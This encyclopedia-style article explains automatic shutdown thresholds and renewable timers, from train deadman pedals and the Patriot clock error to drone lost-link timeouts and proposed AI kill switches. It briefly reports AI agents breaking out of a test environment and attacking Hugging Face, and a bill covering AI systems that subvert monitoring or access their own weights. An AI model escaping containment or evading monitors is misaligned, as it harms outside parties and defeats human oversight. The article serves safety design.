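# Automatic deactivation thresholds for autonomous systems: time limits and degraded safety features

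## What an automatic deactivation threshold is

An automatic deactivation threshold is the elapsed time or signal value at which an autonomous system switches itself off or drops to a safer mode without a human order. Engineers build such thresholds into weapons, vehicles, aircraft and medical devices, and researchers have proposed them for AI chips and for software agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The threshold is reached either when a fixed time has passed, as with landmines that disarm themselves, or when something safety depends on stops working properly, as when a vehicle loses its obstacle detection or a drone loses its radio link.

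The pedal in a train driver's cab is an old and simple example of automatic deactivation. The driver keeps a foot on it while the train runs, and if the foot comes off for more than a few seconds, the motors lose power and the brakes go on. The raised pedal is the *trigger*, the condition that deactivates the system without anyone ordering it. The few seconds are the *threshold*, the value at which the trigger fires. The switch under the pedal is the *monitor*, the part that measures whether a *safety feature* still works. A safety feature is anything whose loss raises the risk of harm, in this case the driver's alertness. *Degradation* is any performance below the level on which the argument for the train's safety depends, from drowsiness to collapse. *Deactivation* means that the system loses its ability to act on its own, wholly or for some functions, whether or not the electricity stays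 on. The *safe state* is the condition of acceptably low risk in which the system should end up. For a train this is usually a standstill, but stopping in a tunnel during a fire would not be safe.

The pedal can fail in two ways. If a driver lifts his foot to ease a cramp and the brakes come on, that is a *false stop*, a deactivation when nothing was wrong. If he collapses and the weight of his leg holds the pedal down, that is a *missed stop*, in which something was wrong and the system deactivated too late or not at all. A shorter delay applies the brakes sooner when a driver collapses and releases the pedal, but it also causes more false stops. Changing the delay doesn't help when the driver's leg holds the pedal down, because the switch measures pressure on the pedal, not whether the driver is awake.

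### Automatic and commanded shutdown

An automatic deactivation threshold differs from what is usually called a "kill switch", which is a control that a person must decide to use. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) gives the red button beside an escalator as the simplest example of such a commanded shutdown, since anyone can see the hazard and anyone may press the button. His example of a chemical plant includes automatic shutdown, in which sensors, control logic and shutdown valves bring the process to a defined safe state when a measured condition crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power or signal has the same effect.

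Commanded and automatic shutdowns may end in the same result, such as a closed valve or a revoked password. A commanded shutdown requires someone to notice the danger, have the authority and means to act, and do so. An automatic one depends on a working monitor and a well-chosen threshold, which someone may have set years earlier without knowing the circumstances in which it would trigger.

### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

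Most of the proposals that drew attention in 2026, like most existing law, concern commanded shutdown. Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found binding stop requirements in only seven. He sorts these requirements into a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a capacity to halt that the developer must build into the system. A developer might meet some of these requirements with an automatic cut-off, but no category requires one.

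The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. According to Anadolu Agency, it would apply to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million, and to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from such a system. These companies would have to keep the ability to refuse new requests, restrict users, cut computing power, disable single capabilities or shut the model down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, and defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

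Under the bill, an official could issue an order if unintended AI conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but reaching these thresholds would not automatically shut a system down. Other covered incidents include a system subverting a monitoring mechanism or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). An automatic trigger might detect these events within seconds, while the bill would give a company 15 days to report them. The bill still needs to pass both chambers and receive the president's signature, and it lapses if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Perez, writing on 4 October, found that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI.

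In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a similar shutdown switch. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November. Its central proposal, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, would let state officials halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of it. The order would take effect before court review, would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and would end when the danger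 had passed.

Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* presents the state's power as a backstop if a company refuses to contain its own system. The recommendations are not binding without legislation, and California's legislators cannot introduce new bills until 7 December 2026.

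### The "and/or" in the text on autonomous weapons

Automatic triggers appear by name in the negotiations on autonomous weapons. States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft by the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), characterizes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The measures it says states should take include timely deactivation "and/or" the inclusion of "self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanisms".

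The first half of that clause does not specify who deactivates the weapon, but it presumably means a person, since every alternative in the second half begins with "self". If so, a state could satisfy the clause with a radio command alone, and the weapon could continue attacking if an enemy jammed the radio. A state could also use only a timer, but then nobody could call the weapon back before the timer ran out, even if civilians entered the area. A state addresses both problems only if it follows the "and", which the draft leaves optional.

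The clause also does not quantify "timely" or specify whether elapsed time, a lost link or a failed sensor should trigger self-deactivation. Two neighbouring clauses partly address these omissions. One would have states limit how long a weapon operates autonomously, though a commander could do that through planning, without an onboard timer. The other would prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. If running time counts as a mission parameter, a weapon could not extend its own deadline.

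The December 2025 draft was explicitly provisional. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a further version of 5 June 2026 and a final report. In a UN transcript, the group's chair tells a preparatory committee that the experts adopted that report by consensus on 4 September. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 states joined the consensus, and the text was not yet public. The "and/or" is therefore best read as what states had provisionally accepted at the end of 2025, not as the agreed wording.

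The experts' work left the legal nature of any instrument undecided, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In November the treaty's Seventh Review Conference also left it undecided and gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

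### Why automate the stop, and why not

The argument for automatic triggers starts from the ways people fail at commanded ones, which include not acting at all. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Trained people also fail to act. Airline rules require pilots to break off an unstable landing approach, but Perez cites a finding that they do so in about 3% of cases.

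Sometimes the person who can stop a system does not know that it needs stopping. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Hugging Face managed to end the attack but did not know who was behind it. Four more days passed before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. Harm can also happen too fast for a person to intervene. Perez imagines an agent that liquidates an investment portfolio before its owner can read the confirmations.

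Perez also tried to count such failures. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms from AI, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He developed his coding rules on 80 of them. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400, recording whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using a procedure he had set in advance and kept the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central.

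Nothing interrupted the system in 972 of those incidents, about 80%. A stop was available but unused in 340 of the 972, and possible but not in place in the other 632. Perez coded no incident as impossible to stop, even in principle. Of the 241 stops that occurred, only 32 came from a technical cut-off inside the system, the category closest to an automatic trigger. Companies, agencies, courts and service providers made the rest.

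The 340 unused stops are the most direct support for automation, since in those cases somebody could have acted and did not. The 632 absent stops are more numerous but support it less directly, because in 506 of them Perez judged the gap to be legal. The means to intervene existed, but nobody had the authority to use them or to compel their use. A timer would do little, for example, about a court that relies on a biased risk score. The other 126 lacked the technology, which is the main gap where machines act physically or on their own and accounts for 30 of the 35 absent stops that involved agentic systems. In one of these technical cases, the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, the cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The car lacked a monitor, so a threshold would have had no signal to be compared with.

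These counts are rough. The two models agreed on feasibility in only about 60% of incidents before Perez resolved the differences, and he changed five of the 24 hard cases he re-examined where they had agreed. The split between legal and technical gaps also depends on his decision to code deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Because the database collects things that went wrong, and successful automatic stops rarely make the news, 32 probably understates how often such stops succeed. For the same reason, the 80% figure is not an estimate for AI systems in general.

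The case against automatic triggers is that stopping can cause harm. An emergency stop can throw escalator riders off their feet. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, so an abrupt halt may cause the release that operators feared. The plant has to shut down in a set order instead. A halted train affects the trains behind it, and a halted software agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. Automation can also give attackers another target. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers.

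Thresholds are also set in advance for a range of situations, and a person on the spot may see that the current one is different. An assistant that drifts from its task by small, reasonable steps may never cross a threshold that applies to single steps. This objection seems weaker than the one about harmful stops, since a monitor can watch for patterns. Perez cites a study in which a monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred.

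How much weight each side deserves depends mostly on whether harm develops faster than a person can respond and whether the system can reach a safe state from nearly anywhere. The case for an automatic trigger is strong when both are true. Where stopping is dangerous, the trigger may still be worth having, but it should start a controlled wind-down or a switch to a reduced mode. A system can also combine an automatic trigger with human intervention. Perez suggests that in some cases it is safest for the machine to stop itself first and then summon a person.

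### From trigger to safe state

Every automatic deactivation follows the same sequence. Time passes or a safety feature degrades, and a clock or monitor detects this. The control logic compares the reading with the threshold to decide whether to deactivate the system. The system then acts, for instance by braking or by revoking an agent's passwords, and reaches the safe state. Detection is easy with a fixed time limit because it only requires reading a clock, but the clock gives no information about whether anything is wrong.

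The delays along the way add up. If detection, decision and action take times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the trigger prevents the harm only if

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ < *T*,

where *T* is the time from the degradation to the harm, and *t*₃ runs until the system has actually reached the safe state. For a fast train the pedal's few seconds are the small part of this sum. Braking to a standstill may take most of a minute, and no choice of threshold shortens it.

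## Fixed limits on running time

A limit on running time cannot detect faults, so it is useful only where elapsed time is a proxy for something that matters. Elapsed time can represent accumulated error, total exposure to risk, or the age of the information or permission behind the system's launch.

A system can get worse as it runs because errors accumulate, such as rounding errors in a clock, memory that a program never releases, or dirt on a lens. A restart or a cleaning may return it to its original condition. Exposure also grows with time, even if the system never gets worse. A buried mine may be no more sensitive on its hundredth day than on its first, but more people have walked over the ground by then, and restarting the mine's clock would not protect them.

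Information and permission can become outdated while the machine still works properly. A drone may carry a target's position from twenty minutes ago, or a commander's approval for an attack on a road that civilians have since started using. Restarting the drone updates neither, so someone has to check the position again or reconsider the approval. The time limit should run from when the information was last known to be correct, which may be well before anyone switched the drone on.

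### From a risk budget to a number of hours

For accumulated error and exposure, the limit follows from the *hazard rate* λ(*t*), the chance of a dangerous failure per hour at time *t*, given none so far. Let *S*(*t*) be the probability that the system reaches time *t* without such a failure. In the next short interval d*t*, a fraction λ(*t*)d*t* of the surviving systems fail, so

d*S*/d*t* = −λ(*t*)*S*(*t*).

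With *S*(0) = 1, the solution is *S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(*t*) d*t*). The probability of a dangerous failure by time *T* is therefore

*P*(*T*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(*t*) d*t*).

The designers choose a risk budget *B*, the largest probability they will accept for one run, and set the limit at the time when *P*(*T*) reaches *B*. If the hazard rate is constant, the integral is simply λ*T*, and

*T* = −ln(1 − *B*)/λ ≈ *B*/λ

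when *B* is small. A rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and a budget of 1 in 1,000 give a limit of about 10 hours.

Estimating λ is difficult because a test programme in which nothing dangerous happens only puts an upper bound on it. By a standard rule of thumb, testers need about 3/λ hours without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ. In this example, they would need 30,000 hours of testing to justify a 10-hour run.

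A fixed limit also stops many healthy machines. In the example, about 999 systems in 1,000 reach the tenth hour without a dangerous failure, so nearly every deactivation is a false stop. False stops are acceptable for a warehouse robot that can park itself and wait, but they would be unacceptable for a ventilator.

If the failure rate is constant, restarting the system does not make any later hour safer. Two five-hour runs have a combined survival probability of exp(−5λ) × exp(−5λ) = exp(−10λ), the same as ten unbroken hours. The limit only caps exposure, and only if the system then stays off. If an operator keeps restarting the machine, a hundred ten-hour runs add up to 1,000 hours of exposure and about a 9.5% chance of a dangerous failure, even though each run stays within its budget. To limit total exposure, the timer should count hours across all runs, or the designers should set the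 budget for the machine's whole life.

### When a restart helps

Restarts become valuable when the hazard rate rises with running time. Suppose that

λ(*t*) = 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵*t* per hour,

with *t* in hours, so that a fresh system starts at 10⁻⁵ and each hour of running adds as much again. The integral is 10⁻⁵*T* + ½ × 10⁻⁵*T*². For 100 unbroken hours it comes to 0.001 + 0.05 = 0.051, and the probability of a dangerous failure is about 5%. Nearly all of that comes from the growing term.

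Now suppose the operator resets the system every 8 hours. Each full period contributes 0.0004 to the integral. Twelve full periods and a final 4-hour period add up to 0.00492, which gives a probability of about 0.5%. The total running time is the same, but the system never runs long enough between resets to become dangerous.

That tenfold gain depends on the reset fully restoring the initial state. The table shows what happens when the restoration is only partial. A "half-effective" reset leaves the system as worn as if it had run for half as long.

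| Pattern over 100 hours | Probability of a dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| No resets | 5.0% |
| Reset every 8 hours, fully effective | 0.5% |
| Reset every 8 hours, half-effective | 1.2% |
| Reset every 8 hours, no effect on the cause | 5.0% |

Resets can also be dangerous in themselves, for instance because a radar is blind while its computer reboots. If each one carries a probability *c* of a dangerous failure, then resetting every τ hours gives an average risk per hour of roughly

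*a* + *b*τ/2 + *c*/τ,

where *a* is the initial hazard rate and *b* is the amount by which it grows each hour. The sum is smallest when τ = √(2*c*/*b*). With the growth rate above and a risk of 1 in 10,000 per reset, the best interval is about 4.5 hours, and more frequent resets add more risk than they remove. Some equipment fails mostly at start-up, so that its hazard rate falls as it runs. For such equipment, restarts make things worse from the beginning.

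### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery protecting the Dhahran air base never engaged the missile. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced this failure to a timing error that grew with every hour the battery stayed on (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

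Once a Patriot's radar detects an object that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The system then processes only radar returns from that area, called the range gate. The computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second and had to convert the count into a number with a fractional part, in registers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the conversion lost a little precision. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second counted, which adds up as follows.

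| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army could have derived a time limit from information it already had. Israeli units had recorded a 20% shift of the range gate after 8 hours of running. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, it reaches 50% after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been on for more than 100 hours.

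The shift also grows in proportion to the target's speed. The Patriot's designers expected to face aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, but a Scud travels at about 3,750. For a range gate of the same width, a 20-hour limit against Scuds corresponds to 50 hours against the fastest of these aircraft. The designers also expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving. These moves presumably limited running time without a written rule, but that limit disappeared when the Army put the batteries in permanent positions.

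Rebooting the system fixed the problem by resetting the clock to zero, and took 60 to 90 seconds. A battery rebooted every 8 hours would have been out of action about 0.3% of the time.

The Army's Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Its officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users were not running their batteries for 8 hours or more at a time, but they still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. The message did not define "very long". Officials told GAO they had presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail to track its targets, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February,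 the day after the attack.

That message warned about running time but did not give a limit, so a crew in its thirtieth hour could not have learned from it that its battery was already past the limit. The crews also had little chance of finding the limit themselves. Portable data recorders were available and would have revealed the drift, but US commanders decided not to use them because they feared that the recorders might cause an unexpected shutdown.

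An automatic trigger would have been easy to add, since the clock that caused the problem also recorded the hours since start-up. The software could have compared that number with a threshold such as 8 hours. A warning that let the crew choose a quiet minute to reboot would have been better than a forced reboot, which could have come in the middle of an attack. Even then, the system could still have missed a Scud, because a well-placed range gate gives the best chance of tracking the missile but does not guarantee a hit.

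### The Boeing 787's 248 days

Unlike the error in the Patriot, which grew gradually, a fault in the Boeing 787 was harmless for months and then took effect suddenly. The FAA (2015), the US aviation regulator, ordered operators to switch off their 787s' electrical power periodically. A software counter in the generator control units, which manage the supply from the generators, overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. The units could then all enter failsafe mode at once, and the aircraft would lose all alternating current, which could cause loss of control in flight.

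The 248-day limit probably comes from a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which would overflow after 2³¹ hundredths, or 248.55 days. The hazard rate from this fault is therefore close to zero until the last day, when it becomes very high. Cutting power every week gives no more protection against this fault than cutting it every few months, as long as the interval stays safely below 248 days.

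Having several generators did not help, because control units that receive power at the same time also keep the same count. Failsafe mode is a reasonable response when one unit can no longer track its own state, but when every unit enters it at once, the whole electrical supply shuts down unnecessarily.

The FAA's time limit relied on people to perform a maintenance task, with no automatic trigger on board. Unlike the Patriot crews, however, these crews had a required action at a set interval. The limit was temporary, and *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2018) later replaced the repeated power-downs with new software for the control units. Where a manufacturer can remove the accumulating error, a repair is better than a time limit because it does not depend on maintenance crews remembering to act.

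### Landmines that expire

International law already sets numerical limits on running time for some landmines, whose danger comes from how long people are exposed to them. The United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) is part of the CCW, the treaty under which states are negotiating on autonomous weapons. Its limits apply to all anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. Each of these mines must have a self-destruct mechanism and a back-up that makes the mine inoperable. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of emplacement. With the back-up included, no more than 1 in 1,000 activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days.

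Of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to 10 may still be live after 120 days. If self-destruction fails at the full permitted rate, the back-up may fail in at most 1% of the remaining mines. Designers cannot show that the mines meet the 120-day limit by testing each mechanism separately and multiplying the failure rates, because a hard landing may break both mechanisms in the same mine.

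The back-up is what the protocol calls self-deactivation, the irreversible exhaustion of a component the mine needs, such as a battery. Self-destruction works only if the clock keeps counting, the circuit sends a firing pulse and the detonator responds. A fault at any of these steps leaves a live mine in the ground. But a mine with an electric fuze cannot fire without voltage, and its battery runs down chemically whether or not the clock still works, so most faults in the electronics cannot extend the mine's life.

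A battery is a crude timer because temperature and electrical load both change how fast it drains. That may be one reason why the protocol allows the back-up until day 120. The method does not work for a purely mechanical fuze, which needs no electricity. A deactivated mine still contains its explosive, and a deminer cannot see from the outside that the battery is flat. The protocol does prohibit an anti-handling device that goes on working after the mine has stopped.

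The benefit of a timer is easiest to see in mine-days, with one mine-day meaning one live mine in the ground for one day. Ten thousand mines without timers produce 3.65 million mine-days a year. If 9,000 of them instead explode on day 30, 990 stay live until day 120, and 10 stay live indefinitely, the first 120 days produce 390,000 mine-days and each later year adds 3,650. These figures assume that real devices meet the permitted failure rates, which field testing would need to confirm.

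Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without either mechanism inside a marked area if they fence or otherwise protect it, monitor it to keep civilians out, and clear the mines before abandoning it. Protecting the area takes the place of a time limit. Directional mines, which throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees, may stand outside such an area for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays right beside them and keeps civilians away. The unit enforces this limit, so the mine doesn't need a timer.

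The protocol requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to have, to the extent feasible, a mechanism that destroys or neutralizes the mine and a back-up that stops it from working once it no longer serves its military purpose. It does not set a number of days. A timer cannot detect when a mine has stopped serving its purpose, so whoever sets the timer has to guess in advance how long that will take.

### Time and area in US weapons policy

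US policy on autonomous weapons leaves the same judgement to commanders. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets no maximum running time for these weapons and expressly excludes mines. It requires testing, training and doctrine to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

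This limit is meant to keep a system from acting on outdated information or permission. In a hypothetical case from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The formation has broken up by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether they may search for the tanks one by one. In 20 minutes, a tank moving at 40 kilometres per hour could reach any point within about 13 kilometres of its last known position, an area of some 560 square kilometres. After 40 minutes the area is four times as large, because it grows with the square of the delay.

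The example also shows why the directive limits both time and area. An area limit keeps the swarm out of places the commander never considered. Without a time limit, however, the drones could keep searching the permitted area long after the tanks had left and other vehicles had arrived.

If an enemy jams the radio, the weapon cannot receive further input from the operator and has to end the engagement. That may leave an armed drone in the air. The requirement to end the engagement does not prescribe an onboard timer or specify what the weapon should do afterwards.

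The directive's wording may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) to issue an updated directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June and says it puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger US troops, allies and partners. He said the existing procedures ensure geographic limits and the ability to terminate, among other things, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

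The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published its analysis. The 90 days ended on 3 September without news reports of a reissued directive, so it is unconfirmed whether the 2023 limits on time and area still apply in their original form.

### Limits on conversation length

For chatbots, the natural unit is the turn, which is one user message and one reply. A language model responds to the text already in the conversation, and that text grows with every turn, regardless of how much time passes between turns. Errors can therefore accumulate in a conversation as they did in the Patriot's clock, but no formula predicts their growth.

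Microsoft imposed a limit of this kind in February 2023, soon after it opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to testers. The company had found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone its designers had not intended. It capped use at five turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the conversation before the user could begin another. Microsoft reported that most users found their answers within five turns, which helps to explain why it could set the cap so far below 15. It began to relax the cap within a week.

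In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In its example, the model may correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages over a long period, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

Neither announcement included a failure rate per turn, which the derivation above needs to produce a limit. The rate might rise steadily, jump at a certain length, or depend more on what the user writes than on how much. Microsoft's five-turn limit is no guide to current models, which handle far longer texts. OpenAI's statement is better evidence that some limit could be useful, but it doesn't show where to set one.

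A new conversation is a complete reset only if nothing carries over from the old one. Some chatbots remember earlier conversations, and a user can paste in a summary of the last one, so the new conversation may resemble the half-effective reset in the table. In OpenAI's example, a hard cap could also cut off a person in crisis mid-exchange. It would be safer for the turn limit to trigger a check of the whole conversation by a separate model, and to bring in a human if that model finds signs of danger.

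## Timers that a signal must keep renewing

A *renewable timer* avoids most of the false stops that a fixed limit causes, because it lets a machine run as long as a signal keeps arriving regularly. The timer counts down from a set value, the *timeout*. Each valid signal resets the count, and if none arrives before the count reaches zero, the timer fires.

A timer that a signal must keep renewing catches failures that nobody foresaw, because the designer does not have to list them. Failures as different as a crashed program, a cut cable, a flat battery and a fire in the control room all stop the signal. An alarm is weaker here because the fault that should trigger it may also destroy the equipment that sends it.

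The timer cannot detect a failure that doesn't interrupt the signal. The Patriot's software at Dhahran kept running while its clock drifted, so it could have restarted such a timer on schedule for more than 100 hours. Engineers have therefore looked for signals that a faulty system is less able to send.

### Watchdog timers

The simplest renewable timer is the *watchdog*, a counter in or beside a computer's processor that the software has to restart at regular intervals. Timeouts typically range from ten milliseconds to a minute or more. If the program hangs, it stops restarting the counter, and when the counter reaches zero, the watchdog reboots the computer or forces its outputs to safe values, for instance by switching off motors and heaters. Some watchdogs have two stages. The first expiry signals the processor to record what went wrong, and the second reboots it whether or not it has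 finished.

The watchdog needs its own clock, because one that shares the processor's clock stops counting if that clock fails. It also has to wait after power-up until the software has loaded. Otherwise it reboots the computer before the program can send its first signal, and does so again after every reboot.

A badly placed restart instruction can keep the timer from expiring when it should. For example, a background routine that restarts the timer every second may keep running after the program that steers the machine has hung. A better design restarts the timer only after checks have passed, such as that each task has reported recently and that memory is not running out.

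A program can also get stuck in a short loop that contains the instruction to restart the watchdog's counter. The loop then restarts the counter thousands of times a second, so a simple watchdog never fires. A *windowed* watchdog accepts a signal only within an interval, say between 15 and 30 milliseconds after the last one. To catch the loop, it has to treat an early signal as a fault. If it only ignores early signals, the loop will soon send one inside the window.

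A *challenge-and-answer* watchdog sends the processor a number that changes each time, and the software must return the right answer before the timeout. Designers can make the calculation use the same instructions that safety depends on, so a processor that multiplies incorrectly will return the wrong answer.

| Fault | Simple watchdog | Windowed watchdog | Challenge-and-answer watchdog |
|---|---|---|---|
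| The program hangs | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| The program loops over the restart instruction | Misses | Fires, if early signals count as faults | Fires |
| The processor calculates wrongly but on time | Misses | Misses | Fires, if the challenge uses the faulty part |
| The program works as written, but from wrong data or towards a wrong goal | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The limitation in the last row is serious for AI agents. An agent that has misread its instructions can still answer every challenge correctly, because nothing in its software has failed.

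### Drivers, spacecraft and drones

Railways have had the same problem with human drivers. In 2003, a train derailed near Waterfall, south of Sydney, after its driver died of a heart attack and his slumped body held the deadman pedal down.

The *Sifa*, a vigilance device on German and some other European railways, requires a change in the signal instead of constant pressure. In its common form, the driver holds the pedal down for 30 seconds, then must release it briefly. If the driver doesn't, a light comes on, then a buzzer sounds for a few seconds, and then the train brakes to a stop. The warnings prevent false stops when a driver has only forgotten to release the pedal, but they also delay braking. If they take five seconds and the driver collapses just after pressing the pedal again, a train at 160 kilometres per hour travels about 1.6 kilometres before the brakes go on. Another version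 also uses the distance travelled since the last release.

Even this signal can continue after the driver has stopped paying attention. East Germany's railway had serious accidents in which drivers had fallen asleep but kept moving the pedal, perhaps from habit. It introduced a version in which a light came on at random times and distances, and the driver had to press a button in reply. Because the light followed no rhythm, a sleeping driver could not respond from habit. Similarly, a program stuck in a loop cannot reuse an old answer when it receives a new challenge.

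On a spacecraft, a *command-loss timer* restarts whenever a valid command arrives from Earth. If it expires, the software treats the receiver as failed and tries a list of remedies, such as switching to the backup receiver, until a command gets through. Voyager 2 recovered from a failed receiver in this way. The timeout must exceed the longest planned gap between commands, or the spacecraft will start this recovery process when the receiver is working. Controllers can also send a command whose only function is to restart the timer.

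A remotely supervised drone uses its radio link similarly. The flight controller, the onboard computer that steers the aircraft, measures the time since the last valid message from the ground. After the timeout, it begins a lost-link procedure that the operator chose before take-off, such as hovering, flying home or landing. The link counts as a safety feature because the operator can't intervene without it, even though the drone may still be able to fly. An enemy can trigger the same procedure by jamming the radio.

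The flight controller has to time messages from the ground, not output from the drone's own receiver. Some hobby aircraft receivers can keep repeating the last stick position after they lose the signal, so the flight controller keeps getting apparently valid commands while the drone flies away.

### Choosing the timeout

Suppose a ground station sends a drone one message a second, the radio loses 1% of messages independently of one another, and the drone starts its lost-link procedure after three consecutive misses. Any three given messages all fail with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. For a loss rate *p* and a limit of *n* consecutive misses, the exact average time to a false stop is

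(1 − *p*ⁿ) / ((1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ) message intervals,

which here comes to 1,010,100 seconds, or about 280 hours. An operator with 100 such drones in the air would have a false stop every 2.8 hours.

Real losses cluster, for instance when a drone passes behind a building. Let *q* be the probability that another loss follows a lost message. Bursts of loss then last 1/(1 − *q*) messages on average. To keep the overall loss rate at *p*, a burst must begin once in every 1/((1 − *q*)*p*) messages, and a fraction *q*ⁿ⁻¹ of bursts reach *n* misses. The average time between false stops is therefore

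1 / ((1 − *q*)*p* *q*ⁿ⁻¹) message intervals.

If losses are independent, *q* equals *p* and the result is again 280 hours. If *q* is 0.8, losses come in bursts of five on average, and a false stop occurs every 13 minutes. The radio still loses only 1% of messages, so an engineer who measured only the loss rate would overestimate the time between false stops by a factor of about 1,300.

| Misses before the drone reacts | Longest delay after a real loss | Time between false stops, independent losses | Time between false stops, bursts of five |
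|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 seconds | 2.8 hours | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 3 seconds | 280 hours | 13 minutes |
| 5 | 5 seconds | 320 years | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 10 seconds | 3 trillion years | 1 hour |
| 35 | 35 seconds | effectively never | 270 hours |

A longer timeout helps much less when losses cluster, and it lets a drone travel farther before the timer expires. At 15 metres per second, a drone covers 45 metres in three seconds and 525 metres in 35.

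The timeout must also leave the drone enough time to reach a safe state. If harm could follow ten seconds after the link fails, and the drone needs four seconds to reach a safe state, the timeout must be shorter than six seconds. With these bursts, a five-second timeout would cause about three false stops an hour. If that is too many, no timeout will work, and the designers need either a second link that fails at different moments or a milder first response, such as slowing down.

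### Permission that expires

A renewable timer can also set how long a permission lasts. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. The paper applies leases to shared files. A workstation keeps a local copy of a file to avoid fetching it from the server each time, but the copy becomes wrong if another user changes the original. The server therefore grants the workstation a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which nobody may change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation crashes or the network breaks, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change.

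The server can thus safely treat the permission as ended even when it cannot reach the holder. If the permission lasted until someone revoked it, the revocation message might never arrive.

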